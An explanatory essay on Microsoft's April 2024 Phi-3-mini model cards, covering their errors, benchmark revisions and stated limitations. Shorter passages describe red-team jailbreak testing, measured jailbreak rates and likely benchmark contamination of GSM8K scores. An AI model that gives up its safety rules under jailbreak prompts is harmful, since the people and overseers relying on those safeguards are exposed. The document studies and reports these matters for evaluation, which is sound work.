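# Microsoft's Phi-3-mini 4K and 128K Instruct Model Cards (April 2024)

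## What the two model cards are and what they contain

In April 2024, Microsoft released Phi-3-mini-4k-instruct and Phi-3-mini-128k-instruct, two small language models (programs that generate text). Both are open-weight, which means anyone can download and run their trained parameters, the numbers that determine a model's output. With each model, Microsoft published a model card, a short document that states what the model is for, where it tends to fail, how Microsoft trained it and how it scored on tests. The card is the closest thing outside developers have to a manual. Both cards appeared on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and in the model catalog of Azure, Microsoft's cloud service.

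### The model card as a genre

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed that developers publish a one- or two-page record with every trained model they release. Electronic components already came with datasheets, but machine learning models had no equivalent. The proposal followed a series of failures that users found before developers did. Joy Buolamwini, then a graduate student at MIT, discovered that commercial face recognition software could not detect her face, and she and others later showed that such systems made disproportionate errors on darker-skinned women. An overall accuracy figure can hide such a fault because the people affected may be a small part of the test set, so the paper's central demand is that developers break down results by group.

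"Model Cards for Model Reporting" suggests nine sections. *Model Details* covers who built the model, when, which version it is, its licence and where to send questions. *Intended Use* names the intended uses and users, and the uses that are out of scope. *Factors* covers the groups of people, recording equipment and environments that might affect the model's performance. *Metrics* explains the choice of measures and how uncertain they are. *Evaluation Data* and *Training Data* describe the datasets. *Quantitative Analyses* gives the results for each factor alone and for combinations, such as age and sex. *Ethical Considerations* covers sensitive data, possible harms and what the developers did about them. *Caveats and Recommendations* covers anything else.

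One of the paper's two examples is a card for a program that detects smiles in photographs of celebrities. Results broken down by age and gender show that the program wrongly labels older men as smiling much more often than it does other people. The other example compares two versions of a classifier for toxic comments. The first version did badly on sentences with words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and the later one did better. The paper recommends a new card for every release because of this difference.

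Mitchell and colleagues expect developers to adapt their list rather than treat it as a standard that a card can pass or fail. They concede that a card's accuracy depends on its makers' honesty, and that no format is likely to prevent misleading results, "whether intended or unintended". They recommend using outside audits and adversarial testing alongside model cards.

### The model and its release

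Phi-3-mini has 3.8 billion parameters, which was small for a language model in 2024. Its two versions differ in context length, the amount of text a model can handle at once. One handles about 4,000 tokens (word pieces) and the other 128,000. After the main training run, Microsoft gave both versions post-training, which teaches a model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. This consisted of supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns from examples of good answers, and direct preference optimization (DPO), in which it learns from pairs of answers where one is marked as better. The MIT licence lets anyone use, change and sell the models with very few conditions. *Phi-3 Technical Report* (Abdin, Jacobs and colleagues, 2024) presents Phi-3-mini as a rival to much larger models that is still small enough for a phone. At four bits per parameter, a compression that Microsoft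 offers for mobile use, the model takes up just under two gigabytes, which supports the claim that it fits on a phone.

Microsoft staff uploaded the first files to Hugging Face on 22 April 2024. According to Axios' *Microsoft releases open-source small language model* (2024), Microsoft publicly announced the model on 23 April and made it available on Azure, Hugging Face and Ollama, a tool for running models on one's own computer.

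Microsoft's launch post refers readers to the model cards for recommended uses and limitations, and to the technical report for safety training and evaluation. The post mentions automated tests across dozens of categories of harm, and manual red teaming, in which people deliberately try to draw harmful output from a model. The April cards describe neither, and contain only a few words on safety post-training and a link to the report. The post also lists reinforcement learning from human feedback as the training method, while the cards list DPO. This is probably careless wording, since both methods train a model on people's preferences and many people use the first name loosely for either.

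### The April card from top to bottom

The April card opens with a two-paragraph summary of the model's size, kinds of training data and post-training methods, in which Microsoft claims state-of-the-art performance among models with fewer than 13 billion parameters. Links to the launch post, the technical report and other file formats follow. Microsoft then describes the intended uses as commercial and research work in English where memory, speed or reasoning matters, and reminds developers that they must do their own checks.

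The "How to Use" section begins with installation. Hugging Face's Transformers library, the usual software for running such models, did not yet support Phi-3 in its official release, so developers had to install a development version or allow the model's own code to run. The section then explains the chat format, which uses markers to separate the user's turns from the model's. The generic template mistakenly has a forward slash where the code for a line break needs a backslash, and the longer example lacks the marker that should close the user's last question. A sample program applies the format to a conversation that starts with bananas and dragonfruit and moves on to a simple equation.

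The limitations section, titled "Responsible AI Considerations", comes before any technical detail about the model. It lists five kinds of failure to expect and five issues for developers to consider.

According to the training section, Microsoft trained the model on 3.3 trillion tokens, using 512 Nvidia H100 graphics processors for seven days. The data end in October 2023, and training took place between February and April 2024. The figures for tokens, processors and time are consistent with one another. By the usual rule of thumb, a training run needs about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, which comes to about 7.5 × 10²² operations for this model. Over seven days, each of the 512 processors would have to perform roughly 240 trillion operations per second, an ordinary rate that is about a quarter of an H100's rated peak. The seven days presumably cover only the main run,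 since the training dates span a much longer period.

Microsoft sorts the training data into three classes:

1. public documents that it filtered for quality, together with educational material and code;
2. new synthetic data, "textbook-like" text written to teach mathematics, coding, common sense and general knowledge;
3. supervised data in chat format, which reflect human preferences about matters such as truthfulness and following instructions.

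The card does not explain where the synthetic text came from. Microsoft's launch feature, *Tiny but mighty*, gives some background. Researchers first took a list of 3,000 simple words and had a large language model write millions of children's stories, each using one noun, one verb and one adjective from the list. Very small models trained on those stories wrote fluently. For Phi-1, an ancestor of Phi-3, the team started with public text chosen for its educational value, had a large model write new material based on it, and filtered the output repeatedly. The feature describes the Phi family's method but not the data mix for Phi-3-mini, so the proportions remain unknown.

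The benchmarks section is a table comparing Phi-3-mini with eight other models on 19 public tests. Two of the eight are larger Phi-3 models that Microsoft had not yet released. According to a note, Microsoft ran every model through the same internal tool. The card then lists four software packages, three types of graphics processor on which Microsoft had tested the model, and versions for ordinary processors and phones, and gives advice for older hardware. It ends with the licence and a trademark notice.

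### What is there, by the standard of 2018

Most of what Mitchell and colleagues ask for has some counterpart in the April cards, though not always under the same heading.

| Section in Mitchell and colleagues | In the April cards |
|---|---|
| Model Details | Size, architecture, dates, licence and a link to the technical report; no version number, contact address or citation |
| Intended Use | Uses, but no use plainly out of scope |
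| Factors | Language, variety of English and representation of groups, in words only |
| Metrics | Test settings; no margins of error |
| Evaluation Data | Names of 19 public tests; the prompts are internal to Microsoft |
| Training Data | Total size and three broad classes; no proportions |
| Quantitative Analyses | One overall score per test |
| Ethical Considerations | General warnings, at some length |
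| Caveats and Recommendations | Advice to developers, in the same section as the warnings |

The serious gap is in Quantitative Analyses. Microsoft warns in the card that the model might work worse for varieties of English that are rare in the training data than for standard American English. Language variety is a factor in the 2018 paper's sense, and the paper's next step would be a score for each variety. The April cards have no such scores, nor any others by group of people, so a developer learns the likely direction of the error but not its size. This was already a practical question on launch day. In the post announcing the model, Microsoft advertised the work of ITC, an Indian conglomerate, on an assistant using Phi-3 for an app that reaches more than a million farmers.

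Some of this is due to the type of model. The paper's examples are classifiers, which give each input a label or a score, so their mistakes are easy to count for each group. A general text generator has no fixed task or set of users, which makes this harder. But evaluators can still give a model the same test questions in several varieties of English and compare the results, so the difficulty is a better reason for reporting partial results than for reporting none.

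"Model Cards for Model Reporting" (2018) accepts that training data may be proprietary, and in that case asks for basic details of how the data are distributed over groups. The April cards give two hints about the training data, both in the section on limitations. They say that the text is mainly English and that the majority of the training data "is based in Python", which must refer to the code, since it can hardly be true of the whole.

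### One text, two cards

The 4K and 128K cards are nearly identical except for the model's name, the stated context length, some links and one column of the benchmark table. They contain the same warnings, word for word, and the same misspellings ("fariness", "guidlines"). They also give the same training details, including a training time of seven days, and neither explains how Microsoft made the 128K model's context length 32 times greater. Both summaries list long context among the abilities Microsoft tested, but none of the 19 tests in either table measures it. This omission matters mainly for the 128K model, because long context is the one feature that sets it apart.

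The 128K card still contains signs that it was copied from the 4K card. The claim of state-of-the-art performance in its summary is about the 4K model. The edit log for Microsoft's *Phi-3-mini-128k-instruct* also shows a larger mistake. The card was first published with the 4K model's results, and a staff member replaced them the same day, leaving the note "Fixes 128k using results table from 4k". The two sets of scores differ on 18 of the 19 tests, but mostly by a point or two, so a reader could easily have missed the mistake.

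The 128K card's log lists eight edits in two days, the last being *Update README.md* by wwwaj (2024). The 4K card went through a similar series, in which sytelus (2024) adjusted the text to match the 128K card in *Phrasing and other minor changes to sync with other readme*. Staff were evidently keeping the two files consistent by hand, which is probably how the wrong name got into the 128K summary. Azure's copy of the 128K card, *Phi-3-mini-128k-instruct* (2024), has a differently worded summary with the right name, but Microsoft Research's web page for the report by Abdin and colleagues has the wrong one.

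Azure's copies of the cards also contained errors. As of 16 May 2024, the hardware advice for the 128K model directed people who wanted the optimized version to the 4K files, although Hugging Face had a link to a 128K version. Azure's card for the 4K model, *Phi-3-mini-4k-instruct* (2024), had a worse error. It lists scores of 70.0 on MedQA, a test of medical exam questions, and 53.8 on MBPP, a set of short programming problems, while Hugging Face lists 53.8 on MedQA and 70.0 on MBPP. The Hugging Face version is almost certainly right, because the 128K model scored 55.3 on MedQA and a later Azure card, Microsoft's *Phi-3-mini instruct (4k)*, lists 56.5 for an updated 4K model. A developer comparing models for a medical application on Azure that May would have seen Phi-3-mini ahead of GPT-3.5, which scored 63.4, and slightly ahead of Phi-3-medium, a model more than three times its size.

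## Intended uses, stated limitations and the duties left to developers

The passages about use and risk were nearly the same everywhere, though the scores on Hugging Face and Azure differed in places. In the April cards, Microsoft recommends Phi-3-mini for commercial and research use in English, in applications that have limited memory or computing power, need quick answers, or require strong reasoning, "especially code, math and logic". The model suits the first two conditions because it is small, so it runs on cheaper hardware and does less arithmetic for each word. The third is a claim about ability that depends on the benchmark table. Microsoft also calls the model a "building block" for features in other products, which implies that developers will add other components around it.

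The cards disagree about whether code is one of the model's strengths. Azure's *Phi-3-mini-4k-instruct* of May 2024 mentions only mathematics and logic. Microsoft also dropped code from the Hugging Face card in the June 2024 update, when it published new weights and rewritten cards under the same names around 1 July. Code returned to the Azure cards in August. The model's coding scores barely changed with the update, so the most likely explanation is that different people edited different copies.

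### A title that promises a list

Below the recommended uses, the April cards have a short passage titled "Use case considerations", where Microsoft states that it did not design or evaluate its models for "all downstream purposes", meaning everything developers might build with them. It asks developers to consider the common weaknesses of language models when choosing a use, then to test for accuracy, safety and fairness and fix any problems they find, particularly where the risk is high. It also asks them to obey relevant laws, such as those on privacy and trade, but names no use that they should avoid.

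The passage ends by stating that nothing in the card restricts or modifies the licence. The card's instructions are therefore advice, and a developer who ignores all of them keeps every right under the licence, though they may be breaking some other law. Microsoft's *models Phi 3 mini 4k instruct*, a later Azure entry, reprints the MIT licence in full. The licence grants broad permissions and disclaims all liability and every warranty, including fitness for a particular purpose.

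In the June 2024 update, Microsoft changed the title of this passage to "Out-of-scope use cases". It also corrected the spelling of "fairness", hyphenated "high-risk" and added a paragraph break, but left the wording unchanged. In the format that Mitchell and colleagues proposed, such a title would introduce uses to avoid, but this passage lists none. A hurried reader might conclude that high-risk uses are out of scope, although Microsoft allows for them by asking developers to test first. Microsoft probably wanted the title to match the usual headings in model cards. Its card for a later model, *Phi 4 mini instruct*, uses the old title again.

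The Phi-3-mini model card advises developers to add extra safeguards for health and legal advice, do more work on bias before the model influences decisions about credit or jobs, and expect worse performance in every language except English. Microsoft could have compiled these warnings into a proper list.

### Five limitations and five matters for developers

The "Responsible AI Considerations" section opens with five limitations, two of which contain facts about Phi-3. The training text is mostly English, and under "Quality of Service" Microsoft warns that other languages "will experience worse performance". It says all the other problems in the list, including worse results for less common varieties of English, can, may or might happen.

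In the other specific item, "Limited Scope for Code", Microsoft states that most of the training code is in Python and uses common packages such as typing, math, random, collections, datetime and itertools. All six come with Python, so a developer who wants code for a web server or a phone's camera is outside the range that Microsoft describes. For other packages and programming languages, Microsoft strongly recommends that people check by hand every place where the generated code calls on other software. The section's other instructions are less precise about when to check and what to look at.

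The remaining three limitations would apply to any language model of the time. The model can leave out groups of people or reinforce demeaning stereotypes, and Microsoft adds that these problems may remain despite safety training. It can produce offensive content, which may make it unsuitable for sensitive settings without further protection. It can also make up plausible falsehoods or give outdated information. These warnings are useful to newcomers who do not know that a fluent answer may be made up, but they do not help anyone choose between Phi-3-mini and a rival, because the card does not show which model has these faults more often.

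Microsoft then lists five matters for developers to consider, none of them specific to Phi-3:

- Allocation: the model may be unsuitable for decisions that affect people's legal status or their access to things such as housing, jobs and credit, unless developers assess it further and reduce its biases.
- High-risk scenarios: developers should assess whether the model is suitable where bad output could be very costly or harmful, as in legal or health advice, and add safeguards to the application.
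- Misinformation: developers should tell users that they are dealing with an AI system. They can also use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the application looks up relevant documents and adds them to the prompt, so that the model can base its answer on them.
- Harmful content: developers should assess outputs in their context and use safety classifiers (programs that detect harmful text) or their own solutions.
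- Misuse: people may use the model for fraud, spam or malware, and developers should ensure that their applications do not break the law.

In an afternoon, a developer can add a notice that users are talking to an AI. Assessing the model's suitability is much harder without a test to run or a score to reach, and Microsoft supplies neither. The item on misuse covers only what developers build, so it doesn't address someone who downloads the model and uses it directly for help with malware.

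### An example: health advice in Spanish

Suppose a developer wants to build an app that answers health questions in Spanish and runs entirely on a phone, so that it works offline. The app fits two of Microsoft's conditions, because phones have little memory and users expect quick answers. But it is not in English, and health advice is one of Microsoft's examples of high-risk use. The April card does not rule out the app. The table shows how each of the ten items applies to it.

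| Item | Bearing on the app | What Microsoft asks for | What the April card lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of service | Worse answers in Spanish than in English | Tests of accuracy | Any score in Spanish |
| Stereotypes | Advice that varies with a patient's sex or origin for no medical reason | Tests of fairness | Any result by group |
| Offensive content | Insulting replies on sensitive subjects | Protections designed for this use | How often it occurs |
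| Unreliable information | Invented or outdated medical facts | Tests of accuracy | An error rate for health advice |
| Code | None, unless the model helps to write the app | Checks by hand | An error rate by language or package |
| Allocation | Relevant if the app decides who sees a doctor first | Further assessment and less bias | An acceptable level of bias |
| High-risk scenarios | Applies directly | An assessment of suitability, and safeguards | A pass mark, or safeguards that would be enough |
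| Misinformation | Users who trust a wrong answer | A notice that this is AI; possibly RAG | How far RAG reduces errors |
| Harmful content | Encouragement of self-harm, for example | Assessment of outputs; a classifier | The name of a classifier, or a tolerable rate |
| Misuse | An app that breaks health or privacy law | Compliance with the law | Which laws apply |

In Microsoft's April benchmarks, both models got nearly half of the MedQA medical exam questions (presumably in English) wrong. An exam score does not translate directly into a rate of bad advice, but these scores are low enough to rule out an app that relies on the model's memory for medical facts. Microsoft does not draw that conclusion in the card.

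The developer would have learned more from the June 2024 update. In it, Microsoft gives the 4K model a multilingual score of 56.7, the lowest of the six models compared. Llama-3-8B, a somewhat larger open-weight model from Meta, scored 66.6. The card does not break the score down by language, so there is still no figure for Spanish, but a developer choosing between small models now has a reason to consider another. Microsoft also says in the update that the model lacks the capacity to store much knowledge of the world, and suggests adding a search engine.

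That suggestion is hard to follow on a phone without a signal. The developer could store reliable Spanish health documents on the phone for the app to search. But in the 4K version, the instructions, conversation, retrieved documents and answer must all fit into about 4,000 tokens, which is roughly 3,000 words of English and probably fewer of Spanish. The 128K version has far more room, but long prompts need extra memory, which phones lack. The card contains all these facts in separate places, and the developer has to connect them.

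### The filter on Azure

Azure's cards contain the same ten items. On 16 August 2024, Soylemezoglu (2024) added a "Content Filtering" section to the Azure cards for the Phi-3 family. According to this section, Azure by default runs both prompts and answers through Azure AI Content Safety, a set of classifiers that detect and block harmful content, and developers can change this in various ways when they put a model into production. Neither the 4K card of 16 May nor Microsoft's 128K card of 20 June has this section. The filter may have been running before August, since the edit shows only when Microsoft began to mention it in these cards. The section does not include how much harmful content the filter catches or which languages it covers, though it links to further documentation.

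People who download the model from Hugging Face get no such filter. The health app never sends anything to Azure, so its developer would have to find a classifier that works in Spanish and is small enough to run on the phone beside the model. The item on harmful content is worded the same in both places, but this developer has to do much more to follow it than one who uses the model through Azure.

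The "use case considerations" passage is missing from a 2026 copy of Microsoft's Azure card for the 4K model. It was there on 16 May 2024, about three weeks after the release, so the original Azure card very probably had it too. Soylemezoglu's edit kept it under the newer title. Microsoft probably did not cut it on purpose, because the same copy lacks other paragraphs that used to follow a list. In one of these, Microsoft makes developers responsible for legal compliance and introduces the five matters for them to consider. Without that paragraph, the two lists run together, and "Allocation" looks like a sixth limitation of the model. Microsoft's *Phi-3-mini instruct (128k)*, the Azure card for the longer-context model, has the same gaps.

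### The longer list in the safety paper

In July 2024, Microsoft published *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* (Haider, Perez-Becker et al.), a paper on how it trained the Phi-3 models to be safe. Its fourth section is a version of "Responsible AI Considerations" that lists the same five limitations as the cards, with small improvements. For instance, it limits the statement about Python to the code in the training data. It also advises people to check all code from the models by hand, including Python that uses only the common packages.

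A revision in August, which also covers the newer Phi-3.5 models, adds two limitations, one of which is that performance and safety may be worse in some languages. Haider and colleagues write that developers are "better positioned to test" for such gaps in their own language and culture, and can then train the model further and add safeguards. This matters for the Spanish app because Microsoft's red team wrote its single-prompt attacks on Phi-3 in English. The paper's safety figures for Spanish are for Phi-3.5, not Phi-3-mini.

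The other new limitation is that answers can become repetitive, unhelpful or inconsistent in very long conversations. The paper suggests limiting the number of turns, which is easy to build into an app, but does not say how many to allow. It also treats privacy as a separate matter for developers, whereas the April cards mention it only as an example of a legal duty. The paper adds healthcare and insurance to the decisions that call for extra work on bias, so an app that ranks patients by urgency would clearly fall under "Allocation".

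Microsoft did not carry these additions over to the cards. The current Hugging Face card for the 4K model still has the five original limitations, and its list of resources does not include the safety paper. A developer who relies on the card would not learn about the problem with long conversations.

In the paper, but not in the cards, Haider and colleagues say they believe that releasing the Phi-3 models has no "meaningful impact on marginal risk", because larger and more advanced models and other open information were already available. Marginal risk is the harm that a release adds to what people could already do. The argument is reasonable for many kinds of misuse, since a spammer with access to a better model gains little from Phi-3-mini. It is weaker when someone wants a model because it is small. Some of the larger models were available only through companies that could filter requests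 and block users, and nobody can do that to a model running on someone's own phone. This objection is limited because other small open-weight models existed. Haider and colleagues ran the same safety tests on some of them, such as Gemma-7B and Llama-3-8B, but they do not use those results in their argument or estimate the added risk. The argument also has little bearing on honest mistakes. If Phi-3-mini makes health apps cheaper to build, more people may get bad advice, even though better models exist.

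### Who should do the checking

Microsoft has much of the information developers need. It can find out how much Spanish was in the training data, has an internal tool for running many tests on any model, and employs a red team. The health app may have been built by two people. In the cards, Microsoft asks them to evaluate accuracy, safety and fairness, and under the licence it accepts no liability if they miss something. Other distributors also pass the task along. NVIDIA's catalog entry *phi 3 mini* states that NVIDIA neither owns nor developed the model and links to Microsoft's card, where Microsoft tells developers to do their own checks.

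It is reasonable to leave some of this work to developers, because only they know who will use the app, which documents it draws on and what happens when it is wrong. The same model could be harmless in a phrasebook and dangerous in an app that calculates doses, so no test at Microsoft can show whether a particular app is safe. Once people have downloaded the model, Microsoft also cannot see what they build, and the MIT licence gives it no right to object to a use.

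This explains why developers must test the finished app, but not why the figures are missing. A score in Spanish, or the rate of offensive replies to a fixed set of prompts, describes the model itself. Microsoft could measure these once and save every developer from repeating the work. It published a multilingual score about ten weeks after the release, so the obstacle cannot have been large.

Microsoft also chose the MIT licence. At the time, Meta and Google attached lists of forbidden uses to the licences for their Llama 3 and Gemma models, although such a list does little to stop someone who ignores it. Even under the MIT licence, Microsoft could have advised against using Phi-3-mini for health questions in languages other than English without taking away anyone's rights, and the developer of the Spanish app would have had a clear answer.

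## The performance figures and safety tests behind the cards

A table of 19 benchmark scores is the only evidence in the April cards for Microsoft's claims about what Phi-3-mini can do. Models of every size have improved so much since 2024 that these scores no longer help anyone choose a model. Readers can still use them to judge the cards by comparing them with Microsoft's later tables and with other people's tests.

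### How Microsoft ran the benchmarks

Microsoft tested every model with the same internal tool. Most prompts were few-shot, meaning they began with a few solved examples ("5-shot" means five). The temperature was 0, so a model always chose the most likely next token and would give nearly the same answers on a second run. But a small test can still happen to contain questions that suit one model. HumanEval, in which models write short Python functions, has only 164 problems, so a three-point lead amounts to about five problems.

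Microsoft states in the cards that it did not tune the prompts for Phi-3. This is more believable because Abdin and colleagues report in a footnote that they left out two hash signs before each question, even though adding them noticeably improved Phi-3-mini's results on many tests. But if two characters can affect results that much, the same prompt may help one model and hurt another, so testing every model with the same tool does not guarantee a fair comparison.

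The technical report gives averages, which the April cards lack. The 4K model averaged 71.2, compared with 68.0 for Llama-3-8B and 75.3 for GPT-3.5, the OpenAI model then behind the free version of ChatGPT. Phi-3-mini beat Llama-3-8B on 14 of the 19 tests. Taken at face value, these results support Microsoft's claim to lead among models with fewer than 13 billion parameters.

### The cost of a longer context

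At launch, Microsoft claimed that the 128K context length had "little impact on quality". Abdin and colleagues name the method used to extend the context, LongRoPE, which changes how a model encodes each token's position so that it can handle much longer texts. Microsoft gave both models the same tests, so readers can check the claim by comparing the two April cards. The table also includes the scores from after the June 2024 update.

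| Test | 4K, April | 128K, April | 4K, updated | 128K, updated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 68.8 | 68.1 | 70.9 | 69.7 |
| GSM8K (school maths problems) | 82.5 | 83.6 | 85.7 | 85.3 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 64.0 | 57.1 | 61.4 | 57.8 |
| HumanEval (Python functions) | 58.5 | 55.5 | 57.3 | 60.4 |
| MBPP (short Python programs) | 70.0 | 62.5 | 69.8 | 70.0 |

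Across all 19 tests in April, the 128K model averaged 1.2 points less than the 4K model. Without TriviaQA, which tests factual recall, and MBPP, which tests writing short programs, the gap is half a point. Microsoft's claim was therefore fair for most tasks but not for those two. On MBPP, the 4K model scored above Llama-3-8B's 65.3 and the 128K model scored below it.

The update closed the gap in coding, so the model could have a long context without the loss seen in April. The gap on TriviaQA shrank to 3.6 points.

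### What changed in the later tables

The rival models' scores changed too. In April, Llama-3-8B scored 38.4 on HumanEval, about 20 points below Phi-3-mini. In the June 2024 update, Microsoft gave it 60.4, three points above the 4K model's new score. A model with the same name and size had solved 36 more problems. The April test probably handled Llama-3-8B badly, perhaps by using an unsuitable prompt or failing to extract its code from the reply, but Microsoft doesn't explain the change in the card.

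The HumanEval correction was the largest of many. Microsoft changed Llama-3-8B's score on 15 of the 17 tests that appear in both tables, raising 12. Phi-3-mini went from leading on 14 of 19 tests to leading on 10 of 18, and its average lead shrank from 3.2 points to 2.1. More than half of the remaining average lead comes from BigBench-Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, where Llama-3-8B's score fell from 68.9 to 51.5. With its old score on that test, Llama-3-8B would be only about 1.1 points behind on average, so the claim that Phi-3-mini leads among small models still holds, but narrowly.

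GPT-3.5's listed score on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, changed from 85.8 to 67.7. The earlier figure matches its TriviaQA score, so someone probably copied it from the wrong row. The technical report contains the same mistake. The error raised GPT-3.5's average by about a point and made Phi-3-mini look worse by comparison, which suggests carelessness rather than an attempt to flatter Phi-3-mini.

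Microsoft's update swapped the scores of two other rivals, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, on MedQA, TriviaQA and TruthfulQA. On TriviaQA, for example, Mistral-7B had 72.3 and Gemma-7B 75.2 in April, but Mistral-7B has 75.2 and Gemma-7B 72.3 in the update. Microsoft also reversed the order of the two columns, so it may have forgotten to move these three pairs of scores, or it may have been correcting an April error. The tables do not show which version is right.

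Some test descriptions changed while the results stayed the same. The April cards and the technical report list GSM8K as zero-shot, meaning the prompt contains no solved examples. The updated card lists it as 8-shot, yet the scores for all five competing models are unchanged. The same happened with AGIEval, a collection of entrance and qualification exams, which went from zero-shot to 5-shot. At least one label for each test must be wrong, and anyone trying to reproduce the scores would not know which to follow.

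The update also added GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four answer choices each. Random guessing would score about 25%, but Gemma-7B scored 2.9% and Mixtral-8x7B, a larger model from the makers of Mistral-7B, scored 6.9%. These scores are so far below chance that the tool was probably failing to recognize the models' answers. Microsoft still included the scores in the averages.

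### How long a document the 128K model can handle

The April 128K card had no long-context results. The later Azure card includes results from five long-context tests. Four involve summarizing long texts such as government reports and meeting transcripts, and one involves answering questions about scientific papers. Microsoft reports an average of 25.9 for the 128K model, against 19.0 for Mixtral-8x7B and 10.3 for Llama-3-8B. The comparison with Llama-3-8B is not very informative, because that model was built to handle only about 8,000 tokens. Llama-3-8B still scored slightly higher than the 128K model on one test, which involved summarizing stories.

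*RULER* (Hsieh, Sun and colleagues, 2024) is a harder test of long context than the usual one, in which a model has to find one sentence hidden in a long text. Most models do that almost perfectly. RULER's 13 tasks include finding several hidden facts among decoys, following a value through a chain of variables, picking out the most frequent words, and answering a question from one relevant passage among many irrelevant ones. Each model gets 500 examples of each task at each of six lengths, or 39,000 in all.

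The team regards a length as "effective" if the model scores above 85.6%, the result of Llama-2-7B, an older Meta model, on texts of 4,000 tokens. Hsieh and colleagues obtained these scores for Phi-3-mini and for Llama-3.1-8B, a later Meta model that also accepts 128,000 tokens:

| Model | 4K | 8K | 16K | 32K | 64K | 128K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 92.2 | 91.5 | 90.7 | 87.5 | 80.6 | 66.7 |
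| Llama-3.1-8B | 95.5 | 93.8 | 91.6 | 87.4 | 84.7 | 77.0 |

By this standard, Phi-3-mini's effective context length is 32K, a quarter of the 128K in its name. Such a gap was normal at the time. Llama-3.1-8B has the same effective length, although its scores fall more slowly as the input grows, and a GPT-4 model with a stated length of 128K reached 64K. The threshold is a convention and the tasks are artificial, so a developer might accept 80% on one real task but need far more than 86% on another. Still, anyone who gives the model a whole book should expect it to miss things.

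These scores probably describe the updated model, because their average is 84.8 and Microsoft's RULER averages are 84.6 for the updated model and 68.8 for the original. People who downloaded the 128K model in April therefore got a version that was much worse at handling long contexts, its main selling point, and the card included no score that showed this.

### Whether the maths scores reflect memorized questions

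GSM8K is public, so its questions can end up in training data, and a model may then repeat answers it has seen. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) tested for this in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* by commissioning GSM1k, a private set of 1,205 new problems in the same style. People wrote the problems without help from language models.

The comparison works only if the new problems are no harder than those in GSM8K. People shown four GSM8K problems and one new one identified the new one 22% of the time, close to the 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.4 new problems and 4.1 GSM8K problems. A model that does clearly worse on the new set has therefore probably adapted to GSM8K in some way.

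The largest drops in accuracy were about 8 points. Zhang and colleagues found that almost every release and size of the Phi and Mistral models did better on GSM8K than on the new problems, while the most capable models of the time showed little or no gap. Phi-2, Phi-3-mini's predecessor, lost 6 points but still solved more than half of the new problems, so it could do arithmetic, though not as well as its GSM8K score suggested.

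This is good reason to think Phi-3-mini's 82.5 is inflated, but a pattern across a family of models doesn't show by how much for any one of them. An 8-point drop would put the 4K model at 74.5, slightly below Llama-3-8B's 77.4. Some Llama models also scored lower on the new problems, so it would still be uncertain which of the two ranks higher.

The gaps may have causes other than memorization. Zhang and colleagues found that models more likely to reproduce GSM8K questions word for word tended to have larger gaps, but the relationship was loose. They suggest that developers may also collect training data that resemble a benchmark, or choose the version of a model that scores best on it. Phi-3's training data could resemble the benchmark, because Microsoft included synthetic text written to teach mathematics. Whatever the cause, a developer with an unusual kind of arithmetic problem would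 have to test the model on it.

### Safety scores that Microsoft left out of the cards

The April cards include no safety scores, although Microsoft had several on the day of release. For the technical report, GPT-4 simulated a user in conversations with each model and then graded the replies. Ungroundedness, which measures how far an answer departs from the information in the prompt, is scored from 0 to 4. The other four rows show the percentage of replies that GPT-4 judged harmful. Lower scores are better in every row.

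| Measure | Phi-3-mini 4K | Phi-3-mini 128K | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ungroundedness | 0.603 | 0.637 | 0.328 | 0.679 |
| Giving out protected third-party content | 23.95% | 21.50% | 37.30% | 38.33% |
| Continuing harmful text | 0.75% | 1.08% | 1.30% | 1.28% |
| Summarizing harmful text | 10.00% | 10.20% | 8.20% | 10.33% |
| Jailbreak (giving up its safety rules) | 12.29% | 12.57% | 13.00% | 11.43% |

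The percentages depend on how high a harm rating Microsoft required before counting a reply. GPT-4 rated harm from 0 to 7. Microsoft counted only replies rated 3 or more in the rows on harmful text, including summaries, but counted any rated 1 or more in the other two rows, including jailbreaks. The 10% for summaries is therefore more worrying than the 12% for jailbreaks.

Phi-3-mini compares well with its rivals on most of these measures, but its ungroundedness score is almost twice that of Llama-3-8B. In the cards, Microsoft advises developers to reduce false answers by supplying the model with relevant documents. This works only if the model keeps to the documents, and Llama-3-8B, a free model about twice the size, was much better at doing so. A developer choosing a model to answer questions from medical leaflets would have wanted the ungroundedness score more than most of the 19 figures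 in the card.

### The "break-fix" cycle

*Phi-3 Safety Post-Training*, the paper from July 2024, describes how Microsoft arrived at these results. Its staff repeated a cycle of five stages:

1. They assembled safety data from public collections and their own examples, using GPT-4 to rewrite some of the public answers.
2. They mixed these data with ordinary training examples in both SFT and DPO.
3. They tested the resulting versions for safety and general quality, and chose the most promising ones.
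4. They gave those to Microsoft's AI Red Team, which worked independently of the people doing the training.
5. They identified the remaining weaknesses and used them to plan the next round of data.

The red team tried single prompts and longer conversations, posing both as ordinary users who ask for harmful content directly and as moderately skilled users who try to bypass the model's safeguards. It worked in English because Microsoft had not trained the original Phi-3 models on curated multilingual data. This is a poor reason, since people can write to the model in Spanish, and a model with little Spanish safety training may be easier to misuse in that language. For Phi-3.5, Microsoft brought in fluent speakers of Chinese, Spanish and Dutch. They found similar safety behaviour across the languages in the larger model they tested, but this result may not hold for Phi-3-mini.

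Microsoft measured the effect of the whole process by testing the models before and after several rounds of it, using prompts from the red team's work. Harmful output fell by 75% on average across the Phi-3 models, so Phi-3-mini's own improvement may have been larger or smaller. The red team's findings had also shaped the training data, so the models may have improved more on these prompts than they would on unfamiliar ones. The process very likely reduced harmful output, but developers can't count on a 75% reduction against new kinds of attack.

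Although the paper appeared after the June 2024 update, its figures for Phi-3-mini almost certainly describe the original weights, because they match those for the 4K model in the April technical report apart from rounding (0.7% instead of 0.75% for harmful continuation, for example). Microsoft added many benchmark scores to the updated cards but no safety scores for the new weights.

### Refusing too little and too much

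A model can avoid harmful answers by refusing everything, so a safety test should also include harmless requests. XSTest, a public test, has 200 unsafe prompts that most models should refuse and 250 safe ones that they should answer. Some of the safe prompts sound dangerous, such as asking how to "kill" a frozen computer program.

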